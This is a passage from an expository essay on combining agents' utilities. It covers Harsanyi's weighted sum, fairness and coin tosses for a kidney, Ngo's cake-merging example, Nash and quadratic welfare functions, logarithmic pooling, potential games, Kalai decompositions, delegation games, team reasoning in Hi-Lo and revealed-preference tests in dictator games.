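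Pitis tests the second method on a person who gradually stops valuing constant play and starts to value an occasional day off. If the original weights never fade, she plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by her first-day preferences. If past weights have no influence, she plays for the first five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.64 by the same measure. If past weights keep 90% of their influence at each step, she plays once, works for 14 days and then takes every tenth day off. This plan lets her later preferences count and is worth 3.11, about 3% less than the first plan.

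## Whether a weighted sum can be fair to the members

People who agree about the odds and are equally patient may still object to a weighted sum, because it depends only on total utility, not on who gets it or what chance the others had. Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi's theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), using a case where two people have equal claims to one indivisible good.

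### A coin toss for a kidney

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, use the example of a donated kidney. Two patients, Ann and Bob, need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The hospital can give the kidney to Ann or toss a coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Ann gets it | Bob gets it |
| Don't toss | Ann gets it | Ann gets it |

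If the kidney is worth 10 to whoever gets it, the total is 10 in every cell, so a sum with equal weights ranks the two policies equally. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Bob a chance. Unequal weights don't help, since the best policy is then to give the kidney to whoever has the larger weight.

The problem comes from the von Neumann-Morgenstern independence axiom, under which mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others doesn't change how the system ranks them. Suppose the system is indifferent between giving the kidney to Ann and giving it to Bob. If we mix a 50% chance of Bob getting it into each option, the first becomes the coin toss and the second is still Bob getting it for certain. The system must be indifferent between those too. So any system that obeys the axiom and treats the two patients alike can't rank the coin toss above giving the kidney to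 either patient outright.

According to *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992), Harsanyi denied that lotteries make an allocation fairer. He added that even if chance did matter, accidents of birth and life history already provide plenty of it, and he asked why an official's lottery would be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Few of us think that randomly shuffling people's genes through genetic engineering would make the world fairer.

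But this reply would also justify an official who gave every kidney to people of his own ethnic group, since before birth anyone might have ended up in that group.

A defender of the sum can still recommend a toss for its effects. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force some passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the crew should have drawn lots, partly to put people with equal rights on an equal footing and partly to guard against "partiality and oppression". The second reason fits a weighted sum because biased officials do damage, but the first doesn't. If we know the official is honest, only the first reason remains.

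The philosopher John Broome suggested counting the unfairness as part of the outcome. If being passed over without a chance harms Bob by 2, then giving Ann the kidney outright produces a total of 10 − 2 = 8, while the toss produces 10 whichever way it lands. The toss now has the higher total, and the system can keep the independence axiom.

This works only if the harm appears in Bob's utility function. If he cares about getting the kidney and not about how he lost it, a planner who subtracts 2 is adding her own view of what is bad for him. Describing outcomes this way also creates a technical problem, because Harsanyi's premises require the system to rank every lottery over the outcomes. If "Bob loses a fair toss" is an outcome, one of these lotteries gives it for certain, but nobody can be certain to lose a fair toss. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that we have to describe outcomes carefully,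 but they don't think Broome's reply settles how to do so, or whether we can do it without contradiction.

They prefer to change how we value chances. Their theory, chance-sensitive utility, allows a chance of something to be a good in its own right, and as with many other goods, each additional amount can add less value than the last. If half a chance of the kidney is worth 6 to each patient, the toss is worth 12 in total, while giving the kidney outright is worth 10. The toss then has the higher sum, but this is no longer Harsanyi's sum, because von Neumann-Morgenstern utility puts a half chance halfway between getting the kidney and not getting it.

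People may also value a half chance of a good outcome at less than half the value of that outcome. In one well-known theory of risk aversion, a person might weight a good outcome by the square of its probability. A half chance is then worth only 2.5 to each patient, so the toss is worth 5 in total. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that if everyone has the same attitude to risk and the Pareto condition holds, the toss is better exactly when the planner is more averse to inequality than the people are to risk. For example, suppose the prize is $100 and Ann and Bob would each accept $40 in place of a half chance of it. The planner should toss the coin if she thinks giving one of them $100 is only as good as giving each $30, but not if she thinks it is as good as giving each $45.

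### Dividing a cake

Maximising a weighted sum can also give everything to one member when the members could share. In 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the example of two agents, Ann and Bob, whose utility is the amount of cake they get. They want to merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. If Ann's weight is larger, she gets all the cake, and if Bob's is larger, he does. If the weights are equal, every way of dividing the cake gives the same total, so the smallest incentive could lead the merged agent to give it all to one of them.

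Several readers thought the example was misleading. One reply was that people usually value extra cake less the more they have. If Ann's and Bob's utilities are the square roots of their shares, equal weights give each of them half. Doubling Ann's weight gives her 80% and leaves Bob 20%.

A more general reply was that any efficient bargain Ann and Bob might strike maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, provided they agree about the probabilities. If we plot every pair of expected utilities they could reach, with hers along the bottom and his up the side, the outer edge is the Pareto frontier, where neither can gain unless the other loses. Because they can use lotteries, this edge has no dents, so at any point on it we can draw a straight line that touches the edge without cutting into the set. The slope of that line gives weights for which that point has the highest weighted sum.

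In Ngo's cake example, the frontier is a straight line, and every split along it maximises the equally weighted sum, including the even one. The merged agent can therefore divide the cake evenly, but it won't give up any of the cake to do so.

Even all-or-nothing merges can be a good deal in advance. Suppose a kitchen gets one of two sets of ingredients each day, with equal probability. The first can make either two cakes for Ann or one for Bob, and the second can make either one for Ann or two for Bob. If they split the ingredients every day, each gets one cake half the time and half a cake otherwise, an average of 0.75. If they always bake for whoever can have two, each gets two cakes half the time and none otherwise, an average of 1. People who care only about their average amount of cake should both prefer the second policy, even though one of them gets no cake each day.

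Ngo largely accepted these points but replied that such deals fail when the bargaining is less than ideal. While negotiating the weights, Ann and Bob each have a reason to exaggerate how hard it is to provide cake for them. If Bob later learns that Ann will always be cheaper to feed, he has a strong incentive to back out. One of Ann's friends could also offer the merged agent cheap pies on the condition that Ann eats them, so that it spends Bob's money on Ann.

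Ann and Bob could reach the frontier by letting Ann decide everything, as long as she took Bob's utility into account. But Bob would have to trust her to keep doing so once she had the power. Ngo expects each of them to keep some control instead, even if their decisions are sometimes inconsistent.

One reader suggested that two AI systems could solve the trust problem by jointly building a successor and checking its code. Ngo thought this might work if the code contained an explicit utility function, but not if the successor was a neural network that nobody could interpret. One of the systems could also change its own preferences beforehand to get better terms, for example by making itself furious whenever it got no cake.

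Ngo therefore wants agents to agree on a procedure that each of them does best by following, such as "I cut, you choose". If Ann cuts a cake into two pieces that she values equally, she gets a piece worth half the cake to her whichever one Bob takes. Bob takes the piece he prefers, which is worth at least half the cake to him.

This protection can leave both people with less than they could have had. Suppose half the cake is chocolate, which is all Ann likes, and half is vanilla, which is all Bob likes. If Ann doesn't know Bob's tastes, the safe cut puts equal amounts of chocolate in both pieces. If she also divides the vanilla equally, each of them gets only half of what they like. An agent that knew their tastes and maximised the sum would give Ann all the chocolate and Bob all the vanilla.

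Ngo extends the idea to single minds, treating an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that bargain. In the post *Coalitional agency*, he asks what could make their agreements binding when nobody enforces them. He suggests that someone who breaks her past self's commitments has little reason to expect her future self to keep the ones she makes now, but he describes the whole approach as speculative.

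His objections to the sum are mostly about handing over power. They are good reasons for Ann and Bob not to give control to an agent that maximises it, at least without some way to check and enforce the deal, but weaker reasons for an outside judge to stop using the sum to compare outcomes.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Scott Garrabrant, another AI researcher, influenced Ngo's view by rejecting the independence axiom. He thinks rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness through earlier or even hypothetical agreements.

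Multiplying the members' utilities instead of adding them shows what giving up the axiom involves. If Ann gets *x* slices of a ten-slice cake and Bob gets the rest, the product is *x*(10 − *x*), which is highest when each gets five. John Nash's solution to bargaining problems uses the same product, with each person's utility measured as the gain over what they would get without a deal.

When there is risk, it matters whether we multiply before or after taking expectations:

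| Option | Ann expects | Bob expects | Product of expected utilities | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) for certain | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| (4, 4) for certain | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

If we multiply the expected utilities, the toss scores 25 and each of its outcomes scores 0. This matches the common view about the kidney, but it violates the independence axiom because it ranks the two outcomes equally but ranks a mixture of them above either one.

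If we multiply the utilities in each outcome and then average the products, the system obeys the axiom. But it violates the Pareto condition, because it ranks (4, 4) above the toss even though Ann and Bob both prefer the toss. By Harsanyi's theorem, any function that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum must violate one of his premises.

Breaking independence seems to create a practical problem. If Ann wins the toss and the hospital then evaluates its options from scratch, giving her the kidney scores 0 and tossing again scores 25, so the hospital will keep tossing forever.

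Epstein and Segal reply that the hospital should remember the chances it has already given. Judged from before the first toss, tossing again makes things worse. If the hospital keeps to the first result, Ann and Bob each have a half chance, and the product is 5 × 5 = 25. If it tosses again whenever Ann wins, her chance falls to 1/4 and Bob's rises to 3/4, so the product falls to 2.5 × 7.5 = 18.75.

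The same problem can affect later decisions. In another of their examples, only one of two people can have good health, which is worth 10, and there are two units of money to share. One unit is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for health and give each person one unit of money. Each person's expected utility is then 5 + 2 = 7, and the product of the two is 49.

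Suppose Ann wins. Following the plan would leave her with 12 and Bob with 2, a product of 24. Giving Bob all the money would leave them with 10 and 3, a product of 30, so a planner who ignored the past would abandon the plan. Epstein and Segal's planner also counts the branch that didn't happen, in which Ann would have had 2 and Bob 12. She therefore maximises

(2 + *u*₁)(12 + *u*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are now Ann's and Bob's utilities. Following the plan gives 14 × 14 = 196, and giving Bob all the money gives 12 × 15 = 180, so she follows the plan.

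This also offers an answer to Harsanyi's point about nature. If nature has already tossed the coin, another toss may reduce fairness. But Epstein and Segal leave open when the counting starts and what weights people have at that point. A hospital would have to decide for itself, for example, whether Ann's good health as a child counts against her now.

They replace independence with two other conditions. The first contradicts independence: if the system is indifferent between two lotteries, but some members prefer one and others prefer the other, it must prefer an even chance of the two. The second is weaker than independence: if the system is indifferent between two lotteries, it must also be indifferent between a 1/3 chance of the first with a 2/3 chance of the second and a 2/3 chance of the first with a 1/3 chance of the second, and likewise for any other odds. These two conditions, the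 Pareto condition and continuity all hold exactly when the system's ranking can be represented by a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities that rises with each member's utility and favours compromises.

In a simple case, this function is the square of the average expected utility minus some multiple of the variance, which measures how far people's expected utilities are from the average. With two people and a multiple of 1, it equals the product of their expected utilities, which is 5² − 0 = 25 for the toss and 5² − 25 = 0 for (10, 0). With a multiple of 0, it ranks options the same way the sum does. With three or more people, the product is no longer quadratic and breaks the second condition.

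Like the product that Shilov and colleagues used for the price of anarchy, these functions require the members to agree on a baseline. Adding 10 to everyone's utility raises the product for (10, 0) from 0 to 20 × 10 = 200 and the product for (4, 4) from 16 to 14 × 14 = 196, which reverses their order.

### Pooling aims so that everyone gains

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) ask when agents can combine so that each is better off. They describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to outcomes. These probabilities represent both what the agent expects and what it tries to bring about. An outcome's welfare for the agent is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. They choose this measure because developers usually train neural networks to maximise the log-probability of the training data. An agent gains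 from joining a group if its expected welfare is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

Suppose Ann and Bob usually order pizza, but Ann sometimes has sushi and Bob sometimes has curry. They can combine their probabilities by averaging them (linear pooling) or by taking the rescaled geometric mean (logarithmic pooling).

| | Pizza | Sushi | Curry | Ann's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
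| Ann alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.36 |
| Bob alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.53 |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.8% | 3.1% | 3.1% | −0.32 |

Linear pooling makes Ann worse off than she was alone, and by symmetry it does the same to Bob. It is equivalent to picking one of them at random and letting that person decide. Lee and colleagues prove that it can never help one member without hurting another. If *P*ᵢ is a member's distribution and *P* is the group's, the member's gain is

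*H*(*P*ᵢ) − *H*(*P*) − *KL*(*P* ‖ *P*ᵢ).

Here *H* is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and *KL* measures how far the group's distribution is from the member's and is never negative. Averaging different distributions gives one that is more spread out than they are on average, so *H*(*P*) is larger than the average of *H*(*P*ᵢ) under the members' weights. The *KL* term can only lower the gains, so their weighted average is negative and at least one member must lose.

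Logarithmic pooling helps both members here because it makes pizza, their shared favourite, more likely. Each member's rare choice becomes even rarer because the other hardly ever chooses it. Ann gets less sushi and more curry than she would alone, but the extra pizza more than makes up for this. Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, a group of any size can contain members who all gain in this way, whatever positive weights they have.

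With only two outcomes, pooling cannot give two agents who differ more of their favourite each, because the pooled probability of an outcome always lies between theirs. Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing between pizza and another dish. If Ann chooses pizza 90% of the time and Bob 60%, pooling gives Ann less of her favourite. If Bob prefers the other dish, both get less of their favourite.

Adding a third outcome doesn't always help either. If Ann chooses pizza 98% of the time, Bob chooses curry 98% of the time, and each chooses each of the other two dishes 1% of the time, any logarithmic pool gives each of them less than a 98% chance of their favourite. Lee and colleagues prove that groups of every size can contain members like these, whom no positive weights can satisfy.

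Logarithmic pooling is still a kind of weighted sum, because it adds up the members' log-probabilities. The group then chooses an outcome at random, with higher chances for outcomes with higher totals. If it always chose the outcome with the highest total, it would order pizza every time.

By this measure, Ann would also do better if she always ordered pizza, which she could do without Bob. Her expected welfare would rise from −0.36 to −0.11. So the gain from pooling depends on comparing the group with an agent that doesn't maximise its own welfare when alone. That comparison may be reasonable for a neural network that chooses at random among possible next words. It is much less useful for deciding whether Ann and Bob should merge if each already maximises their own welfare.

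Lee and colleagues also show by construction that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of the smaller agents that make it up loses. For example, a family that joined a village on these terms could be better off by its own measure while the child was worse off by his.

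## Whether agents' interests reduce to one function, and whether sharing one is enough

Ann and Bob can remain separate agents and still act as if they had one utility function, because sometimes a single function captures every incentive each of them has. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1996 how to tell when such a function exists.

### One function for everyone's incentives

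An exact potential is one function of everyone's actions that changes by just as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes action. Let *a* and *a*′ be two actions open to player *i*, let *o* stand for everyone else's actions, and let *u*ᵢ be player *i*'s payoff. The potential *P* must then satisfy

*P*(*a*′, *o*) − *P*(*a*, *o*) = *u*ᵢ(*a*′, *o*) − *u*ᵢ(*a*, *o*)

for every player. The designer of the drones made *G* a potential by giving each drone its difference utility. When players bring their own payoffs, there may be no potential.

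To test whether a potential exists, suppose Ann switches actions, then Bob does, then Ann switches back, then Bob does, while any other players keep their actions fixed. The potential must then return to its original value, so the gains Ann and Bob made on their own moves must sum to zero. Monderer and Shapley proved that a potential exists whenever this holds for every such cycle. We can then build it by giving one outcome the value 0 and giving each other outcome the sum of the movers' gains along a route to it, since every route gives the same sum.

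Matching pennies fails the test. Ann and Bob each show a coin. Ann wins 1 from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins 1 from Ann if they don't. Suppose both show heads. Bob switches to tails and goes from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. Ann switches to tails to match him and also gains 2. Bob then gains 2 by switching back to heads, and Ann gains 2 by following him. Both coins are back where they started, but a potential would have to be 8 higher than it was at the start, which is impossible.

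The prisoner's dilemma passes. With one common set of payoffs, it looks like this:

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Total | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Only Ann defects | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Only Bob defects | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Starting from mutual cooperation, Ann gains 2 by defecting, and Bob then gains 1 by defecting too. Ann loses 1 when she goes back to cooperating, and Bob loses 2 when he does the same, so the four changes sum to zero.

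But the potential is highest where the total is lowest, because it leaves out how each player's choice affects the other's payoff. If Bob cooperates, Ann's payoff is 3 above the potential whatever she does, and if he defects, it is 2 below. His cooperation therefore raises her payoff by 5 relative to the potential, but she can't affect this 5, so it makes no difference to her choice. Ann's cooperation likewise raises Bob's payoff by 5 relative to the potential, and this makes no difference to his choice.

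The potential function is enough to predict what Ann and Bob will do. If they take turns improving their own payoffs, it rises at every step until both defect. But a planner who maximized it, mistaking it for their common good, would choose mutual defection, the outcome with the smallest total payoff.

Whether a game has an exact potential also depends on the units of each player's payoffs. If we triple Ann's payoffs, the four gains become 6, 1, −3 and −2, which sum to 2 instead of 0, so the game no longer has an exact potential even though nobody's preferences have changed. Dividing Ann's gains by three restores it. Rescaling can't give matching pennies an exact potential, because every move around the cycle is a gain and the sum stays positive.

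### A shared part and a competitive part

A potential hides the conflict between what the players want for themselves and what is good for the pair. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, instead split a two-player game into a cooperative component and a competitive one. If *A* and *B* are the tables of the two players' payoffs, then

*A* = (*A* + *B*)/2 + (*A* − *B*)/2

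*B* = (*A* + *B*)/2 − (*A* − *B*)/2.

Both players receive the shared part, (*A* + *B*)/2. In the competitive part, whatever one gains the other loses. For the prisoner's dilemma, the split is:

| Outcome | Shared part, for each | Competitive part, Ann | Competitive part, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ann defects | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Only Bob defects | 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
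| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the shared part, Ann loses either 0.5 or 1.5 by defecting, depending on what Bob does. In the competitive part, she gains 2.5 either way. Her net gain from defecting is therefore 2 or 1, as before. Ann and Bob have a common interest in cooperating, but the competition outweighs it.

Kalai and Kalai use the split to calculate what each player should get if they can sign a contract and pay each other. Each gets the highest payoff available in the shared part, plus the amount, positive or negative, that they could guarantee themselves in the competitive part against an opponent's best play. In the prisoner's dilemma, this comes to 3 + 0 = 3 each, so both cooperate and no money changes hands.

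When one player is in a stronger position, she gets more. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) works through a game with these payoffs, where we can let Ann choose the row and Bob the column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Ann 120, Bob 40 | Ann 240, Bob 200 |
| Bottom | Ann 600, Bob 80 | Ann 300, Bob 100 |

The largest total payoff is 680, at the bottom left, so the shared part is worth up to 340 to each player. In the competitive part, Ann gets half the difference between their payoffs. She can guarantee herself 100 by choosing the bottom row, and Bob can hold her to 100 by choosing the right column. Ann should therefore end up with 340 + 100 = 440 and Bob with 340 − 100 = 240. They can achieve this by choosing the bottom left and having Ann pay Bob 160.

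Like Groves payments, this works only if a dollar is worth the same to both players. The 2011 version of Kalai and Kalai's paper adds that the split works for any number of players, but the rule for valuing the competitive part works only for two.

### How aligned a group is

Players who share most of their interests should do better together than players who share few. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, try to measure this for principals who each hand their choices to a machine, called an agent. In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beachfront road worth 2, less a penalty if both take the same road. The best average they can reach is 4, with one car on each road. If each could somehow have the motorway to itself, the average would be 6.

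They define four measures, which all run from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- Individual capability is how far up the range of utilities open to it an agent gets, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment measures how close each agent's utility function is to the group's total. It is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences.
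- Collective capability, for agents who each respond perfectly to the others, is how much of the gap they close between the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome.

We can apply the third measure to the games above. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues measure payoffs from their average across outcomes, and take the square root of the sum of squares as the size of a set of payoffs. By this method, matching pennies has a collective alignment of 0 and the prisoner's dilemma about 0.08. The second figure comes straight from Kalai and Kalai's split. The competitive part has a size of about 3.54 and Ann's payoffs have a size of about 3.84, and the score is 1 − 3.54/3.84. (The calculation is this simple only because Ann's and Bob's payoffs vary by the same amount.)

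Sourbut and colleagues then generated random games with about ten outcomes, 25 at a time, and varied one of the four measures while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, perhaps because agents can coordinate easily in such small games.

High scores on some of the measures don't guarantee a good result. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even if every agent is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its principal, the only equilibrium can lose almost all the welfare at stake. This can happen even when collective alignment is arbitrarily close to 1, because the measure averages over all outcomes, while an equilibrium depends on a few comparisons between neighbouring ones.

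Perfect capability and perfect individual alignment also don't ensure the highest total payoff for the principals, because individual alignment requires a machine to share its principal's preferences but not the scale of their payoffs. Suppose Ann's and Bob's machines play the prisoner's dilemma, and Ann's machine uses her payoffs multiplied by three. It still has exactly her preferences. But if the two machines cooperate to maximise the sum of their own payoffs, Ann's machine will defect while Bob's cooperates, because 15 + 0 is more than the 9 + 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Ann then gets 5 and Bob gets 0. This result is Pareto optimal for Ann and Bob, but their total is 5, and mutual cooperation would have given them 6.

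### Common aims and aims of one's own

A prisoner's dilemma can arise even when the players aren't selfish. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two strangers who each have four children in mortal danger. They can't communicate, and each can save either one of his own children or three of the other's.

If each parent counts only his own surviving children, each gets a payoff of 1 when both save their own and 3 when both save the other's. If one parent saves his own while the other helps him, all four of his children survive and all four of the other's die. Whatever the other parent does, a parent who saves his own has one more child survive. So both save their own, and two children survive instead of six.

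Both parents follow the same rule, "save my own child", but the rule gives them different utility functions. Parfit called such aims agent-relative. An agent-neutral aim, such as "that as many children as possible survive", gives everyone the same function. Parfit argued that an agent-relative morality can be self-defeating. When both parents successfully follow the rule, each has fewer surviving children than if neither had followed it.

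Consequentialists, who think everyone should aim at the best outcome overall, avoid this problem. If people's acts together produce the best outcome, none of them could have made it better by acting differently, so all of them have done what the theory requires. Consequentialists can also value more than the number of survivors. If it matters that parents look after their own children, they can make that a common aim too.

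The aim "that parents look after their own children" is different from the aim "that I look after mine". Suppose a mother could leave her child with strangers and thereby allow two other mothers to stay with theirs. Under the first aim she should leave, since two families would stay together instead of one. A mother who thinks she has a special duty to her own child will refuse. No function that everyone shares can represent her view, because the other two mothers, who think they have the same duty to their own children, would each want her to leave.

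Parfit also thought it would be better on the whole if parents kept loving their own children most, even though this love might stop them from saving the larger number of people. A consequentialist can accept this, because she uses the common function to judge which motives are best and may find that the best ones are agent-relative.

Parfit suggested a revision between these positions, in which parents keep their own aims but pursue them jointly. Suppose ten parents can contribute to a project. Each contribution lowers the welfare of the contributor's child by 3 and raises every child's welfare by 1, including that child's, so contributing always leaves a parent's own child 2 worse off than not contributing. But once four parents contribute, each of their children gains 4 and loses 3, so these children do better than if nobody had contributed. On Parfit's revised rule, a parent ought to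 contribute if she believes at least four parents will.

### When one function isn't enough to choose

Parfit admitted that the consequentialist's answer has a gap, because a common aim may fail to direct people towards the best outcome, even though it never directs them away from it. For example, the two commuters both wanted to share a taxi, but each would take the train if he expected the other to.

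The simplest case is a game called Hi-Lo. Ann and Bob each choose High or Low without talking. If both choose High, each gets 2. If both choose Low, each gets 1. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Their payoffs are the same in every outcome, so they share one utility function, and their collective alignment is 1, the highest possible score.

If *p* is the chance that Bob chooses High, Ann expects 2*p* from High and 1 − *p* from Low, so High is better for her only if *p* is above 1/3. To estimate *p*, she has to work out what Bob will do, but his choice depends in the same way on how likely he thinks she is to choose High. Both choosing High and both choosing Low are equilibria, so best-reply reasoning alone gives them no reason to choose High over Low, even though High seems obviously right.

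More altruism wouldn't help. In *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, Gold and Colman (2018) let each player put some weight on the other's payoff and the rest on her own. Because the two payoffs are always equal, any weighted average of them equals the original payoff, so the game doesn't change.

They add that the problem can remain in the prisoner's dilemma too. They claim that equal weights turn the version above into Hi-Lo, but this isn't quite right, because each player then gets 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one defects and 1 if both do, so cooperating is best whatever the other does. The claim is closer to correct when mutual defection is less bad. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 3, while a lone defector still gets 5 and the other player nothing. With equal weights, each player gets 4 if both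 cooperate, 3 if both defect and 2.5 if only one defects, so each should cooperate if she expects cooperation and defect if she expects defection.

### Asking what we should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed an answer called team reasoning, which Gold and Colman defend. A standard player works out what she should do, given what she expects of the others. A player who uses team reasoning works out what *we* should do and then does her part. In Hi-Lo, the best of the pair's four possible combinations of actions is for both to choose High. If Ann and Bob both reason as a team, and both know it, each chooses High.

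So team reasoning changes who is choosing as well as what they value. According to *Cooperation fairness and team reasoning*, most team-reasoning theorists hold that changing the payoffs can't credibly produce the same advice. For example, adding 2 to a player's utility for choosing High would make High worth at least 2 to her and Low at most 1, so she would choose High. But our only reason for attaching the bonus to High is that High is part of the pair's best outcome, which is the conclusion the player was supposed to reach.

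Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what a team reasoner does when she isn't sure the other player is one too. For Bacharach, she maximises the team's expected payoff, given the probability that he is. In the first prisoner's dilemma, if the team's payoff is the total, she cooperates even when she is certain that Bob will defect, because that raises the total from 2 to 5, although he gets all 5 and she gets nothing. In the milder version, cooperating when he defects lowers the total from 6 to 5, so she cooperates only if he is likely enough to cooperate too.

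Sugden doesn't accept such sacrifices. His team reasoners want an arrangement that benefits each of them, and they join in only if they have reason to believe the others will. In his later work, each must do better than the most she could guarantee on her own. In Hi-Lo, a player can guarantee herself an expected payoff of 2/3 by choosing High with probability 1/3 and Low with probability 2/3. If both players choose Low, each gets 1, so a convention of choosing Low also meets Sugden's condition. Gold and Colman point out that his theory then no longer singles out High.

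It is harder to say why Ann should think of herself as part of a team at all. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that an individual can see that a group would bring about results she prefers to any she could achieve alone. Gold and Colman reply that Hurley is judging the group by the individual's goals, and that once we allow both to be agents, we need a reason to put the individual's goals first. The fact that individuals make the choices isn't enough, because strictly the person who chooses is only Ann at this moment, and few of us think that her aims at this moment should override those of her whole life. Gold and Colman doubt that rationality alone can determine which unit anyone should identify with, and suspect that the answer has to come from morality.

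They therefore conclude only that it is rational for Ann to choose High if she identifies with the pair. This is weaker than the claim that High is simply the rational choice, but standard game theory has the same limit, since it takes the player's goals as given.

### Other routes to High

Several theories explain the choice of High without treating the pair as an agent. In the simplest, Ann treats Bob's choice as a coin toss, so High is worth ½ × 2 = 1 to her and Low is worth ½ × 1 = ½. But if this reasoning is sound, Bob can use it too and will choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption that his choice is random.

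Cognitive hierarchy theory avoids the contradiction by dropping the assumption that everyone is equally rational. Players at the bottom level choose at random or by a simple cue, and players at each higher level choose the best reply to those below them. Everyone above the bottom level chooses High. This may describe people accurately, but it attributes their success to mistaken beliefs about each other.

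In social projection theory, Ann expects Bob to do whatever she does, so she expects 2 from High and 1 from Low. She reasons like the trader who imagined the other person using her own strategy, except that Ann believes Bob will match her. Most decision theorists object that her choice is at most evidence of Bob's and doesn't cause it. In another theory, strong Stackelberg reasoning, she chooses as though Bob could anticipate her choice, without believing that he can.

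Thomas Schelling showed that people are good at coordinating on whatever stands out, and the largest payoff does. Other researchers suggest that people choose what they would have agreed on if they could have bargained. Gold and Colman object that the fact that an outcome stands out, or that we would have agreed on it, gives me no reason to do my part unless I already expect you to do yours.

Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried adding a principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. They treated it as a stopgap, and Harsanyi dropped it after an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann about the Stag Hunt. In this game, two hunters get 9 each if they hunt a stag together and 7 each if both chase hares. If only one goes for the stag, he gets 0 and the other gets 8. A hunter does better on average by going for the stag only if the chance that the other will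 do so is above 7/8. A promise doesn't raise that chance, because even a hunter who plans to chase hares has reason to promise to hunt the stag. If his partner believes him and goes after it, he gets 8 instead of 7. In Hi-Lo, a player who planned to choose Low would have no reason to say High.

Experiments leave little doubt that people choose High. In 2010, Nicholas Bardsley, Sugden and two co-authors reported on versions of the game that paid 10 for matching on High and either 9 or 1 for matching on Low. Gold and Colman report that virtually everyone chose High. This doesn't tell us how they were reasoning, because someone who expected the other player to toss a coin would also prefer High, even when Low paid 9 and the expected payoffs were 5 and 4.5.

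To separate the explanations, we need a game in which they imply different choices. Suppose Ann and Bob each pick one of four options that can be told apart only by their payoffs. Matching on any of three of them pays 10, and matching on the fourth pays 9. If Ann expects Bob to pick at random, a 10 earns her 2.5 on average and the 9 earns her 2.25, so she should pick a 10. But if Bob reasons the same way, they will match only a third of the time and average 3.33. Team reasoners will see that the 9 is the only option they can both single out, so they will pick it and get 9.

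The evidence is mixed. Bardsley and his co-authors ran two experiments, one of which strongly supported team reasoning while the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. This split suggests that people reason differently in different settings. Bardsley and Aljaž Ule later tested team reasoning against best replies to a random choice, and Gold and Colman count the results as evidence for team reasoning.

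## What people's choices show

Experiments with High and Low test how people coordinate when their payoffs are identical. Economists use the dictator game to learn how a person trades her own good against someone else's. One player, the "dictator", gets some money and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no choice to make. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) report in their review *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* that many dictators give something, and that the amounts cluster at zero and at half the money.

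We learn little from a single gift, because any choice from one menu fits some utility function. We can detect inconsistency only by watching the same person choose several times at different prices.

### A test for a single function

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and another student they couldn't identify. A token was worth between 1 and 4 points, depending on the decision and on who got it, and each point was worth 10 cents. For example, when a kept token was worth 1 point and a passed token 2, a student who gave up 10 cents gave the other student 20 cents. Each student made 8 or 11 decisions, and the experimenters carried out one of them, chosen at random.

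Suppose Ann divides 40 tokens twice and makes these choices:

| Value of a token | Ann's choice | A choice she turned down |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points kept, 1 passed | Keep 5 (Ann 15, stranger 35) | Keep 12 (Ann 36, stranger 28) |
| 1 point kept, 3 passed | Keep 35 (Ann 35, stranger 15) | Keep 20 (Ann 20, stranger 60) |

When giving was expensive, she chose (15, 35) over (36, 28), which is better for both people than (35, 15). When giving was cheap, she chose (35, 15) over (20, 60), which is better for both than (15, 35). If she likes more money for either of them, her first choice implies that she prefers (15, 35) to (35, 15), and her second implies the reverse. No utility function that rises with both payoffs can produce these choices.

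The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles like this one, however many choices they involve. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices from budgets of this kind satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced them.

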